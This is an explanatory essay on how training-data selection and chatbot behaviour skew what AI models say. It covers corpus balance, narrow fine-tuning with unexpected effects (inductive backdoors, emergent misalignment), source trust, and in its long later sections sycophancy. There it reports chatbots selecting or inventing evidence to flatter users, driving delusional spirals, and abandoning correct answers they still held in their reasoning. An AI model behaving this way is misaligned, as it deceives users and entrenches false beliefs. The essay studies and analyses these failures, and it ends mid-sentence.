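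| Left-leaning share of the text | Chance of a correct answer on A | Chance of a correct answer on B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 42% | 78% | 60% |
| 50% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 80% | 78% | 42% | 60% |

Balance spreads the errors evenly between the parties, but in this example it doesn't reduce them. The developers would do better to check each claim against an outside source, such as crime statistics or water bills, and give more weight to texts that match that source, whichever side they come from. If one side is right more often, exact balance makes the model less accurate.

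Training models to be truthful can also shift their political lean. *Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning* (2026) cites Fulay and colleagues, who found that such training made larger models lean further left. Any set of true statements is a selection, and a different one might have moved the models less or to the right, so this finding doesn't prove that the left is generally right.

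Even the balance between parties is hard to define. Ceron and colleagues found more about renewable energy and minority rights in left-leaning documents, and more about taxes and gun laws in right-leaning ones. A corpus could contain equal amounts of left- and right-leaning text and still be lopsided on each of these subjects. A model trained on it might lean left on energy and right on guns, yet look moderate on average.

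Some real models hold a mix of left-wing and right-wing views, whatever the cause. In *Large Language Models are often politically extreme, usually ideologically inconsistent*, Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) gave 31 models the questions that American legislators, judges and voters had faced. Some models that seemed moderate overall were to the left of strong Democrats on some issues and to the right of strong Republicans on others. Many voters have a similar mix of views.

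Models also don't always preserve the political balance of their input. *When Bigger Isn't Better* (2026) had models summarise sets of articles with equal numbers from the left, the centre and the right. Centrist material made up 4% to 22% of the summaries, not a third. Most models overrepresented the right, while the smaller Qwen 2.5 models favoured the left.

Ceron and colleagues ask developers to document what is in a corpus rather than aim for equal balance, since giving every opinion the same room would include defences of Nazism. Andrew Hall, one of the researchers behind the survey that Harrison describes, found that people trusted a chatbot more when it was instructed to be neutral. But he warns that users may see a factually wrong answer as neutral and a correct one as biased. Hall and colleagues planned to test this next, with questions on which the facts are clear.

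## Old bird names: what a model infers from a narrow training set

Models trained only on text from before 1914 or 1931 give old-fashioned answers because their training data contains nothing newer. A modern model can start doing the same after very little fine-tuning, which is further training on a small, chosen set of texts. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (December 2025), Betley and colleagues reported fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to name birds. Each example paired a request for a species with one of 208 names from Audubon's *Birds of America* (1838) that have since fallen out of use. For instance, Audubon called the black-legged kittiwake the "Kittiwake Gull".

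*Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-4.1 then took on a broad nineteenth-century persona. The test questions had nothing to do with birds. They asked, for example, which diseases to worry about most and which inventions would most change everyday life over the next twenty years.

The effect is much weaker in open models, whose weights anyone can download. Clarke and colleagues ran a version of the experiment on two small ones, putting a user's name, Michael, in front of every request. After training on 600 examples with old names, at most 10% of the models' answers to general questions seemed to come from the nineteenth century. One question was how many states the US has, and the answer in 1838 would have been 26.

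Even 10% is probably too high, because the Claude model that scored the answers was lenient. When a person checked 220 answers that it had marked as nineteenth-century in related runs, only 55.5% had a consistent persona. Many of the rest just contained archaic or historical fragments.

### Guessing the writer

The usual explanation starts from the fact that people are fairly consistent. According to *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), working out a speaker's traits, values and style can make their text easier to predict. Pretraining rewards good predictions, so it may teach a model to represent many kinds of writer and infer which kind wrote a given text.

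Suppose that, before the first bird name, the odds are 999 to 1 that the answers come from a present-day writer rather than one from the 1830s. Suppose also that a present-day writer, asked for a bird, gives a disused name one time in a thousand, and an 1830s writer one time in five. Each disused name then multiplies the odds of an 1830s writer by 0.2/0.001, or 200.

| Old names so far | Probability of an 1830s writer |
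|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% |
| 1 | 17% |
| 2 | 98% |
| 3 | 99.99% |

A single shift towards writing like someone from the 1830s makes all 208 bird names more likely at once, though training could instead raise the probability of each name separately. The shift also makes outdated answers about medicine and machines more likely, and the training set contains no examples that counteract this.

Using old names for birds and answering everything else as usual is a third possibility that fits the examples equally well. The examples can't rule it out because they are all about birds, just as Anna couldn't tell from her reports which filter they had passed through. The model's behavior on other topics then depends on which change training produces most easily, which may be why GPT-4.1 and the small open models behaved so differently.

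Some evidence for the writer explanation comes from emergent misalignment, where a model trained on bad answers in one subject starts to misbehave in others. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) traced this to internal patterns that resemble kinds of character, such as a "toxic persona". Strengthening or weakening these patterns changed the misbehaviour. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that such patterns form early in pretraining and still steer the finished chatbot, so fine-tuning may only have to strengthen an existing character. Fine-tuning may not be necessary, either. Berczi, Kim and colleagues put biographical facts about a historical figure in a prompt, and after about ten facts the model began to identify as that person (*In context learning alone can induce weird generalisation*).

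Other results fit less well. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) explains the spread of bad behaviour by similarity. The further a prompt was from the training prompts in the original model's internal representation, the less the trained model misbehaved on it, with an average correlation of about −0.7. This explanation doesn't require a character, but it seems harder to apply to the bird names, since a question about banking doesn't look much like a request to name a bird.

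*Story Imprinting* (2026) reports a result that is harder to explain as a model inferring who wrote its training text. Models fine-tuned on third-person stories picked up the characters' traits, including quirks such as mentioning crows after an unrelated cue, even though a story about somebody else is no evidence about who the assistant is.

### A person with an old bird book

Someone who reads Audubon today can see the date on the title page, so they learn the names as what people used to call these birds and don't conclude that it is 1838. GPT-4.1 was fine-tuned on the names without a date. Fine-tuning also trains a model to produce the writer's words itself, whereas reading teaches a person about the writer.

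The examples also used the chatbot's ordinary voice, which probably matters. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) describes models that learned a behaviour while playing a role, such as a playful mentor. The behaviour spread more widely when the researchers had first made the role respond like the model's default character.

Navarro, Dry and Lee point out in *Sampling Assumptions in Inductive Generalization* that people also make assumptions about how someone chose the examples they see. Suppose a learner sees five bird names, all old, and wonders whether the category is all 1,000 bird names or only the 200 old ones. If a teacher picked the five at random from the category, each is five times as probable under the narrow category, so together they favour it by 3,125 to one. If the names happened to turn up and the teacher only confirmed that each belonged, they favour neither category. A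 reader usually has some idea how the examples were chosen, but the bird examples gave GPT-4.1 no such information.

### Recovering what someone left out

If a model can learn from training who wrote a text, it might also learn what someone removed from it. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) considers developers who delete dangerous knowledge from a corpus but leave hints to it in other documents. Treutlein and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5, now a very old model, on about 25,000 statements of the distance or direction between five unnamed places and known cities. One of the places, "City 50337", was Paris. The known cities were all at least 2,000 km from the unnamed place, so that a near neighbour couldn't reveal the answer.

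When asked directly, the models named the right city 56% of the time on average. They could also use what they had inferred to answer a multiple-choice question about the local food, giving the right answer a probability of 57% when the wrong options came from neighbouring countries.

In another task, the models saw only the results of individual coin flips. Their estimates of each coin's bias were not very accurate, but models trained on a coin that lands heads 80% of the time assigned a higher probability to 80% than models trained on a 70% coin did. Treutlein and colleagues could use this difference to identify which coin the model had seen for 22 of 24 versions of GPT-3.5. They stress that the ability was unreliable and that they had built the training sets for the purpose, whereas pretraining text is full of irrelevant documents.

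GPT-3.5 already had information about where Paris is and what people eat there, and lacked only the link to the code name, so calling the city result the recovery of a missing fact would overstate it. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) found that adding a fixed set of numbers to the model's internal calculations, much as Tam did to steer political text, can produce the same kind of inference. Fine-tuning may therefore just push "City 50337" towards a concept the model already has. The same limit applies to *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (2025), which describes 20 models trained to give hints about a secret word that never occurs in their training conversations, because the secret words were all common English nouns.

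Filtering causes a different problem in the coin example. If someone deleted three in four tails before training, as Anna's channel did with bad reports, a model that combined the remaining flips perfectly would estimate that a fair coin lands heads 80% of the time. Combining scattered evidence identifies the process that produced the text, including any filtering.

*Under the Influence* (2026) comes closer to testing a real omission. It compares small models trained on a full corpus with models trained on the same corpus minus the texts that support certain facts. The Wikipedia corpus supported 3,221 of the facts tested, and the full model was right and the filtered one wrong on only 261 of these. This is weak evidence that the filtered model recovered the missing facts, because the full model answered only 13.4% of the complete test correctly, so there was little knowledge to lose. The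 test was also multiple choice, which makes lucky guesses more likely.

### Learning which sources to trust

*Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) treats a source's reliability as another hidden cause that a model can infer from its training text. The main evidence is an experiment by Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*. They gave famous people random code names and fine-tuned a 2.8-billion-parameter model on definitions, such as "xyz Cleopatra", and on questions and answers about the code names. Each definition began with one of two meaningless tags. Definitions with the first tag always agreed with the answers elsewhere in the training set, and those with the second never did.

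The researchers then trained the model on new definitions, some with each tag. All the new definitions were correct, and this time the training included no questions. Afterwards the model answered questions about the new code names better if their definitions had carried the reliable tag. The difference was small but statistically clear, and was noticeable only in models with at least a billion parameters.

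"Trust" may be the wrong word for this, for two reasons. When asked directly who a code name stood for, the model did even better with definitions that had a tag it had never seen than with those that had the reliable tag, and the researchers couldn't explain why. And when the tags were accurate 95% of the time, the model relied on them too much, absorbing false definitions from the reliable source more than true ones from the unreliable source.

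The tag counted as reliable only because its definitions agreed with the rest of the training text. Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn that conspiracy theories and common misunderstandings could look reliable for the same reason. If 80% of the articles in a corpus praise a government, an outlet that always praises it will predict the other articles better than one that reports both sides, so this kind of learning would favour the wrong outlet.

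Pretraining text also seldom comes with source labels. *The SMeL Test* (2025) notes that models see documents in no particular order and without information about their origin, so they have to tell sources apart mainly by style. Developers can add this information, and *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) describes doing so by putting each document's web address before its text for the first 90% of pretraining. Tests with scrambled addresses suggested that the labels help mainly by grouping documents from the same source. Users could then steer the model by starting a prompt with a suitable address. In experiments with artificial languages, however, *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) found that labels improved performance on tasks with long prompts but not short ones.

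Labelling a text as false may have little effect on a model trained on it. In informal experiments posted on the forum LessWrong, gabeorosan fine-tuned models on false documents and found that the warning "The document below is false" was mostly ineffective. Attributing the document to a known fiction author, or having a credible expert deny it, worked better. Models can also fail to use information they have about a source. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) describes a benchmark, Learn2Discern, that separates this failure from misjudging the source.

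### Correcting a corpus from within

To correct her estimate, Anna had to know that her reports had passed through a filter and how strong it was, and then use both facts. The bird-name results suggest that a model can learn from training what kind of source a text comes from. But GPT-4.1 then wrote like that source. To correct for it, the model would have had to give an 1838 text less weight on questions about today.

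Adding more representative text can worsen the bias it is meant to correct. Clarke and colleagues kept the 600 requests in which Michael received old bird names and added 20,000 in which James and Alice received names from the same book that are still in use. This reduced old names to 3% of the examples, but the share of nineteenth-century answers to Michael's general questions rose from 8% to 72% in one of the models, while James and Alice still got mostly modern answers.

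They think the old names alone could be explained by either Michael or the bird question, and that the modern names show which it is. The added text confined the skew to one user instead of removing it, much as a chatbot can be more favourable to China's government in Chinese than in English. This happened in small models during fine-tuning, and nobody has tested it in pretraining. Added data doesn't always leave a skew in place, since *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* found that a little harmless data, even on unrelated subjects, can reverse emergent misalignment.

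People who inspect a training set may not predict how it will affect a model. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) used an automated search to produce 6,575 ordinary-looking training sets with unexpected effects on a model. Machine learning researchers predicted an effect correctly in 63% of trials, where guessing would give 50%, and a leading language model was correct in 86%. The search favoured sets whose effects were hard to predict, so people would probably do better on typical training data.

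Researchers can also inspect the trained model. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) shows that comparing a model's internals before and after fine-tuning can reveal what the new text was about. This comparison isn't possible for pretraining, because no earlier model exists.

None of these experiments tests whether a model can work out how its own corpus was selected and correct its answers. Researchers could adapt the coin task to test this by deleting three in four tails, scattering a few documents about the deletion through the training text, and asking for the coin's true bias. A model that answered 50% would have made Anna's correction. If it could describe the deletion but still answered 80%, it would be making the same mistake as many of Enke's participants, who knew how their evidence had been selected but didn't correct for it.

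## Chatbots that choose examples to suit the user

Developers choose a language model's training corpus before anyone talks to it, so the same selection affects every user. The chatbot then makes a second selection during the conversation, which differs from user to user. It can mention only a little of the evidence relevant to a question, and what it mentions may depend on what the user seems to believe. Choosing evidence to suit the user is a form of sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with or validate what the user has said.

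Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, treat sycophancy as biased sampling. A user tells a chatbot their hypothesis and asks for more evidence. An unbiased source would draw an example from the world regardless of the hypothesis, but a sycophantic chatbot draws one that fits it. The user then treats the example as independent evidence. The user's only mistake is about where the examples come from, and they can make it without wanting the hypothesis to be true.

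Suppose the user believes each hypothesis $h$ with probability $p(h)$, and states one of them, $h^*$, with probability $p(h^*)$. The chatbot replies with an example $d$, drawn as if $h^*$ were true. The overall chance of seeing $d$ is then the sum of $p(d\mid h^*)\,p(h^*)$ over all the hypotheses the user might have stated. The same sum is the denominator of Bayes' rule, so the two cancel, and the user's average belief in $h$ after the example is

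$$\sum_d \frac{p(d\mid h)\,p(h)}{\sum_{h'}p(d\mid h')\,p(h')}\,\sum_{h^*}p(d\mid h^*)\,p(h^*)=\sum_d p(d\mid h)\,p(h)=p(h).$$

On average, the conversation does not change beliefs. This result holds whichever hypothesis is true, because the calculation does not take the truth into account.

Individual users do change their minds, because each example makes the user more likely to state the same hypothesis again. Over many rounds, this has the same effect as choosing one hypothesis at random at the start, according to the user's initial beliefs, and drawing every example from it. If 100 users each start by giving the truth a 10% chance, about 10 will eventually become nearly certain of the truth and about 90 nearly certain of something false, so their average belief in the truth will still be about 10%.

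### A game about three numbers

Batista and Griffiths tested this with a game that the psychologist Peter Wason invented in 1960. Wason told people that 2-4-6 fitted a hidden rule and asked them to work out the rule by proposing other triples. The rule was any three numbers in increasing order. People who guessed "even numbers rising by two" tended to try triples such as 8-10-12, which fitted both their guess and the real rule. *Failing to Falsify* (2026) reports that 6 of Wason's 29 participants got the rule right on their first attempt and 21 found it eventually.

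In the new version, the rule was that all three numbers must be even, and a chatbot based on GPT-5.1 supplied the triples. The 557 participants saw 2-4-6, guessed the rule and rated from 0 to 100 how likely they were to be right. They then did the same for two more triples. The researchers gave the chatbot different instructions for different groups.

| Triples the chatbot gave | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
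|---|---|---|
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 points |
| Even numbers that broke the person's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 points |
| Even numbers that fitted the person's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
| No instructions on which triples to give | 5.9% | +5.4 points |

Users of the unmodified chatbot, in the last row, became more confident although 94% of them were wrong.

There are 125,000 ways to choose three even numbers up to 100, counting different orders separately and allowing repeats. In only 48 of them do the numbers rise by two. If the chatbot had drawn 8-10-12 at random from the triples that fit the rule, that triple would be about 2,600 times as probable under "even numbers rising by two" as under "any even numbers". If it chose the triple to fit the user's guess, 8-10-12 is equally probable under both rules and is no evidence for either.

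A fifth group used a chatbot that was told to praise people and make them feel intelligent, but not which triples to give. In this group, 11.8% found the rule, so adding praise did no obvious harm beyond that of the unmodified chatbot. The choice of examples seems to matter more than praise.

The difference in discovery between fitting and rule-breaking triples could easily be due to chance, though the difference in confidence could not. Batista and Griffiths report that the unmodified chatbot and the one with fitting triples were statistically equivalent, but they counted any difference in discovery of less than 11.9 percentage points as equivalent. Even the rule-breaking group's 14.1% is within that distance of 5.9%. The large gap between random triples and the unmodified chatbot is much better evidence, although it was not among their planned main tests.

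Dropout rates also differed between groups. In the random group, 16.1% gave no final confidence rating, compared with 1.8% of those who saw fitting triples. Perhaps people left because the random numbers frustrated them. But the difference in dropout can't explain the main result. Even if a fifth of the random group had left, and all of them would have missed the rule, about 24% of the group would still have found it.

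Random triples worked better than triples chosen to prove people wrong, perhaps because a random triple can rule out more guesses at once. One of the researchers' chosen triples, 2-8-14, refutes "rises by two" but still fits "rises in equal steps". A random triple such as 40-6-18 would rule out both.

### One round with an ideal reasoner

In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) study a more serious version of the problem. One group has documented almost 300 cases in which people became highly confident in outlandish beliefs after long conversations with chatbots. In one case, an accountant with no history of mental illness became convinced within weeks that he was trapped in a false universe. Chandra and colleagues asked whether this could happen to someone who reasons perfectly.

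The simulated user starts out 50% sure that vaccines are dangerous, when in fact they are safe. Each round, the user voices one of the two views, choosing it with a probability equal to their current belief in it. The bot then receives two news headlines and passes one on to the user. Each headline is either reassuring or alarming, and the probability that it is reassuring is 3/5 if vaccines are safe and 2/5 if they are dangerous.

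Suppose the user has just said that vaccines seem dangerous. This is how three kinds of bot would respond:

| The two headlines | Chance | Impartial bot | Flattering bot that must tell the truth | Flattering bot that can invent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both reassuring | 36% | Reassuring | Reassuring | Alarming |
| One of each | 48% | Either | Alarming | Alarming |
| Both alarming | 16% | Alarming | Alarming | Alarming |
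| **Chance of an alarming reply** | | **40%** | **64%** | **100%** |

Because the user assumes that the bot is impartial, they take an alarming headline to be one and a half times as probable if vaccines are dangerous. Seeing one therefore raises their belief that vaccines are dangerous from 50% to 60%. This makes the user more likely to voice that fear again in the next round, and a second alarming headline would raise the belief to 69%. Once the user has heard twelve more alarming headlines than reassuring ones, the belief passes 99%.

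Chandra and colleagues varied the probability $\pi$ that the bot flatters in each round rather than being impartial. For each value they simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds and counted how many users ever became 99% sure of the falsehood. This was rare with an impartial bot but significantly more common with a bot that could make things up, even at $\pi=0.1$. At $\pi=1$, half of the users became that sure of the falsehood and the other half became convinced of the truth, depending mostly on which view they had voiced first.

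With these settings and no limit on the number of rounds, the chance of ever becoming 99% sure of the falsehood can be calculated exactly:

| How often the bot flatters ($\pi$) | Can invent headlines | Must tell the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| Half the time | 31% | 6% |
| Always | 50% | 15% |

Within 100 rounds, some of these chances are a little lower.

False headlines would do harm even without flattery. If a bot invented every headline by tossing a coin, about 23% of users would become 99% certain of the falsehood within 100 rounds. But Chandra and colleagues found that, at every level of $\pi$ above zero, headlines invented to suit the user did more harm than random ones.

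### Why true headlines can still mislead

When vaccines are safe, a flattering chatbot that passes on only true headlines still gives a worried user alarming ones 64% of the time. That is slightly more often than if vaccines were dangerous and the chatbot were impartial, in which case 60% of the headlines would be alarming. The worried user therefore gets a slightly worse impression of safe vaccines than an impartial chatbot would give of dangerous ones.

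An undecided user has some protection, because they sometimes say that vaccines seem safe and then usually hear something reassuring. If the bot always flatters but must tell the truth, its headlines tend to suggest that vaccines are safe as long as the user's belief in danger is below about 71%, and that they are dangerous once it is higher. A few unlucky rounds at the start can therefore raise a user's belief above the level at which the conversation tends to correct it. *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* (2026) presents a more general mathematical model of such conversations, which also has two stable outcomes, one of them delusional.

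Chandra and colleagues then modelled a suspicious user, who knows exactly how the bot may flatter but not how often. This user starts by treating every value of $\pi$ as equally likely, and updates their beliefs about the bot and the vaccines together. Far fewer of these users became convinced of the falsehood, but at some values of $\pi$ the risk was still higher than with an impartial bot. True headlines misled suspicious users more effectively than invented ones. With a bot that could invent headlines, the risk was higher when $\pi$ was between 0.1 and 0.5. Above 0.5 it fell, because the flattery became obvious. With a bot that had to tell the truth, the risk was significantly higher from 0.2 upwards.

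Chandra and colleagues suspect that flattery is harder to detect when every statement is true. The figures above show why. A user who keeps voicing the same fear can hardly tell 64% from 60%. Voicing the opposite view would be a much better test, because the flattering bot in the safe world would then give a reassuring headline 84% of the time, compared with 40% for an impartial bot in the dangerous world. But the more convinced users become, the less often they voice the opposite view, so they are less likely to see the evidence that would change their minds.

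However, the effect on suspicious users can't be large. People whose assumptions are correct should be wrong about 1% of the time when they are 99% sure of something. So for every such user who becomes 99% sure of danger when vaccines are safe, at least 99 must do so when vaccines are dangerous. The share who wrongly become 99% sure of danger therefore can't exceed 1/99, or about 1%, averaged over the values of $\pi$ they consider possible. Most of the harm in this model comes from users who wrongly trust the bot. But as Chandra and colleagues point out, even a small increase in risk matters when a billion people use chatbots.

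### How often real chatbots give way

Chandra and colleagues take a rough guide to $\pi$ from a 2025 test that found sycophancy rates of 50–70% in leading models. This range may be too high for the harm they describe because, according to Batista and Griffiths, the models in that test changed from a right answer to a wrong one in only 14.7% of cases.

Newer models do much better on simple tests, such as whether they retract a correct answer when the user objects. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) reports failure rates at or near zero for several recent models and treats this as a sign that this kind of test has become too easy.

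Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026) found a different result in longer arguments. In *SPINE*, they had a language model play a mistaken user who never gives in and offers a new argument every turn. Some conversations began with a question that assumed something false, and others with a request for advice that assumed a stereotype. The researchers counted how often the tested model ended up asserting the user's false belief as its own view.

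| | False fact, within 5 turns | False fact, within 25 turns | Stereotype, within 5 turns | Stereotype, within 25 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% | 0% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% | 9% | 21% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% | 30% | 55% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% | 41% | 62% |

The figures for false facts include the 2–8% of questions that the model did not answer correctly even at the start. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 is markedly less sycophantic than its predecessor, but it still gave in on about three-quarters of the false facts. Where the researchers could read a model's written reasoning, it often still contained the right answer when the model gave in. DeepSeek's model, for example, wrote in its reasoning that it would be a lie to agree that traffic lights detect cars by weight, and then agreed.

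Few real users argue this relentlessly. Still, the results suggest that a fixed $\pi$ is too simple, because a model that corrects a user at first may flatter them twenty messages later.

A Brazilian study of 21 models comes closer to showing chatbots selecting true claims to suit the user, which is different from giving in to a false one. La Banca (2026), in *Artificial intelligence acts as an ‘ideological chameleon’ and may deepen political polarization*, reports that all 21 shifted their answers towards the user's politics when they had information about whether the user was on the left or the right. The answers left out facts and opinions that conflicted with the user's view, though they weren't factually wrong. The shift was larger on public safety and the economy than on corruption and democratic institutions.

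Conversations in which people developed delusions also provide some evidence. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) found that chatbots attributed grand significance to the user in 37.5% of their messages. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) fitted two statistical models to such logs, one in which the user and the chatbot influenced each other and one that left out the chatbot's influence on the user. The first fitted much better, which supports the feedback loop that Chandra and colleagues assume. These logs come from people whose conversations went badly, so they can't show how often that happens. Chatbots also differed in *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), where people who graded simulated conversations described GPT-4o as reinforcing delusions, while GPT-5 mostly challenged them, though often after a short remark that seemed to agree.

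### Do users allow for flattery?

One broad test found the opposite of what the two theories might suggest. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave about 1,500 Americans ten tasks each from a set of 30, such as dividing money with a stranger, forecasting a company's earnings or estimating a tax bill. Participants first said which way they were leaning. Some then talked to a chatbot for about three minutes before making a final choice, while others went straight to the final choice.

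The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, with 62% of the arguments it raised supporting the user's initial leaning. Yet it narrowed the gap between the choices of people who leaned in opposite directions by about a fifth. It also made users' answers more accurate on tasks that had a right answer. Conlon and Schwardmann asked 249 researchers to predict the result, and 82% expected the gap to widen.

A second version of the chatbot, instructed to help people feel confident in their leaning, gave arguments for that leaning 77% of the time. It had no clear effect on the gap. Sycophancy therefore pushed people apart, but only enough to cancel the benefit of the advice. On tasks with a right answer, this version raised people's confidence about as much as the ordinary chatbot did, but its effect on accuracy was less certain. This is a milder form of the result in the number game.

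Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that users expect some flattery and subtract it. Suppose the right answer is 0, two users start at +1 and −1, and each averages their own opinion with the corrected answer. The chatbot has the right answer but shifts it by 0.5 towards each user, so they see +0.5 and −0.5. If both expect a shift of 0.5, they subtract it and get 0, then move to +0.5 and −0.5, which halves the gap between them. If they don't expect any flattery, they move only to +0.75 and −0.75. If the chatbot shifts its answer by 1.5 when they expect 0.5, the corrected answers match their starting opinions, so they don't move.

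People who used AI at least weekly converged more than those who used it less, as expected if experience teaches people to discount flattery. But frequent users may also differ in other ways, such as being better at getting useful information from a chatbot. The simplest explanation of the main result is that 38% of the ordinary chatbot's arguments opposed the user, whereas a sycophantic chatbot in Batista and Griffiths's theory never supplies an example that contradicts the user's hypothesis.

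This chatbot doesn't seem to have been unusually honest. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same opening messages to 102 other models, and every one gave more arguments for the user's side than against it. Most were less sycophantic than the ordinary chatbot in the experiment. But the conversations were short, and few of the tasks involved people's identity or politics.

People may find it harder to discount flattery when a chatbot is judging their own behaviour. Cheng et al. (2026, *Science*) found that chatbots affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did when asked for personal advice. Participants who discussed a real conflict with a sycophantic chatbot became more convinced that they were in the right. The Decoder reports that this effect persisted when participants were told the advice came from an AI and when the chatbot used a neutral tone. However, Conlon and Schwardmann point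 out that the study compared the sycophantic chatbot with one built to be critical, so it doesn't show whether people would have been better off without any chatbot.

### Checking elsewhere and asking for objections

Chandra's simulated user gets information only from the chatbot. Suppose a user who is nearly certain that vaccines are dangerous also reads randomly chosen headlines, 40% of which are alarming. If the bot always flatters the user but must tell the truth, about three headlines for every two items from the bot are enough to start moving the user away from that belief. If the bot can make things up, it takes more than five headlines for every item from the bot.

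A chatbot's sycophancy can also depend on which answers users check. Cheng and Reshidi (2026), in *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification*, imagine a company that wants its model to look as reliable on every subject as on the ones it advertises. Users don't know how good the model is on their subject, so they judge it by its answers. A well-informed source often gives answers the user didn't expect, so a weaker model can look better by exaggerating. Cheng and Reshidi prove that exaggeration is the company's best policy if users check every answer equally often. If users check surprising answers sufficiently more often than others, the best policy makes some answers sycophantic, because an answer that agrees with the user is less likely to be checked.

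This is a theory about incentives, and there is no evidence yet that companies train models this way. But checking only what seems surprising is risky even if nobody exploits the habit, because users who do so will catch errors that contradict their beliefs and miss errors that agree with them.

According to La Banca, Zanoni Dias, one of the Brazilian researchers, recommends asking the chatbot for a neutral analysis with arguments for and against. The number game gives some support for this. People who saw triples that didn't fit their guess found the rule more often than users of the unmodified chatbot, but only half as often as people who saw random triples. Asking for objections to one's own view also selects the evidence, and may leave other mistaken assumptions unchallenged. Asking for typical cases, without first saying what one believes, would be closer to seeing random triples.

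## How much an AI's word is worth as evidence

Someone who asks a chatbot a question without revealing their own opinion still has to decide how much to believe the answer. The model was trained on more text than any person could read, but that text is skewed, the developer usually hasn't published it, and post-training may have changed the answers. The model may also be unable to identify what its training text left out.

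Philosophers call this kind of evidence testimony. *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, a thesis on AI systems as sources, notes that definitions of testimony usually require an intention to communicate, which present-day AIs probably lack. *Experts or Authorities?* (2024) argues that AI systems can't have genuine expertise, however accurate their predictions. But an AI's statement can be good evidence even if it isn't testimony and the AI isn't an expert. A thermometer has no intentions, but its reading is evidence of the temperature because the reading would probably have been different if the temperature had been.

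We can weigh a chatbot's answer the same way, by asking how much more probable the answer is if it is true than if it is false. Suppose a model gets yes-or-no questions right 80% of the time, whichever answer is correct. It is then four times as likely to say "yes" when the answer is yes as when the answer is no, so a listener who thought yes and no equally likely should become 80% sure of yes after hearing it.

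Suppose a model biased towards praise calls a good clinic good 95% of the time and a bad clinic good 60% of the time. Its praise is weak evidence, because a good clinic is only about 1.6 times as likely as a bad one to receive it. Its criticism is stronger evidence, because a bad clinic is 8 times as likely as a good one to receive it (40% against 5%). A listener who knows which way a model is biased should therefore give more weight to answers that go the other way.

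### When five models agree

People often check one chatbot's answer by asking another. Suppose five models are each right 80% of the time on a yes-or-no question, and all five answer yes. If their errors are independent, five yes answers are $0.8^5/0.2^5 = 4^5 = 1{,}024$ times as likely if the correct answer is yes as if it is no. Someone who initially thought yes and no equally likely should now be 99.9% sure that the answer is yes.

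Now suppose there is a 30% chance that all five are repeating one shared source, such as a widely copied web page, which is itself right 80% of the time. The evidence is then worth

$$\frac{0.7\times0.8^5+0.3\times0.8}{0.7\times0.2^5+0.3\times0.2}\approx7.8,$$

and the listener should be only 89% sure. Five independent models would all be wrong about once in 3,000 questions, but a single bad source misleads all five once in every five questions. Even a 1% chance of a shared source lowers the evidence from 1,024 to about 143 to 1.

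Asking more models doesn't help for long:

| Models that all agree | Evidence if independent | Evidence with a 30% chance of a shared source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 to 1 | 4 to 1 |
| 2 | 16 to 1 | 7.8 to 1 |
| 3 | 64 to 1 | 9.1 to 1 |
| 5 | 1,024 to 1 | 7.8 to 1 |
| 10 | about a million to 1 | 5.3 to 1 |
| 20 | about a trillion to 1 | 4.1 to 1 |

Once three models agree, each additional model that agrees weakens the evidence. Twenty independent models that are each right 80% of the time would all agree on only about one question in 90, so if twenty do agree, they are probably repeating the same source. Four votes against one would be stronger evidence here than five against none, because a single dissenter shows that the models aren't all copying one source. The strength of the evidence then rises to 64 to 1.

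### How often models make the same mistake

Real models fall somewhere between full independence and perfect copies of each other, so researchers have measured how much their errors overlap. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compares hundreds of models' answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. On one, with 71 models, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. On the other, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

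Models can share more wrong answers than random picking would predict because some wrong answers seem plausible to almost everyone, including people. The overlap therefore doesn't prove that the models learned their mistakes from the same text. But whatever the cause, shared mistakes make agreement among models weaker evidence than the same number of independent votes.

The mistakes of more accurate models overlapped more, even when the models came from different companies and had different designs. One pair, from Google and Writer, gave the same wrong answer 99.9% of the time, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two models.

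*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found an even larger overlap in models' errors in a specialised subject. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but voting often failed to select the correct answer. Users can't identify the best model unless someone has already tested the models on questions with known answers.

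Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, calculated how many independent votes a panel is worth. Nine models from seven companies read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli counted an answer as right if it matched the majority of 100 people. If the average correlation between two models' errors is $\bar\phi$, then $k$ models are worth

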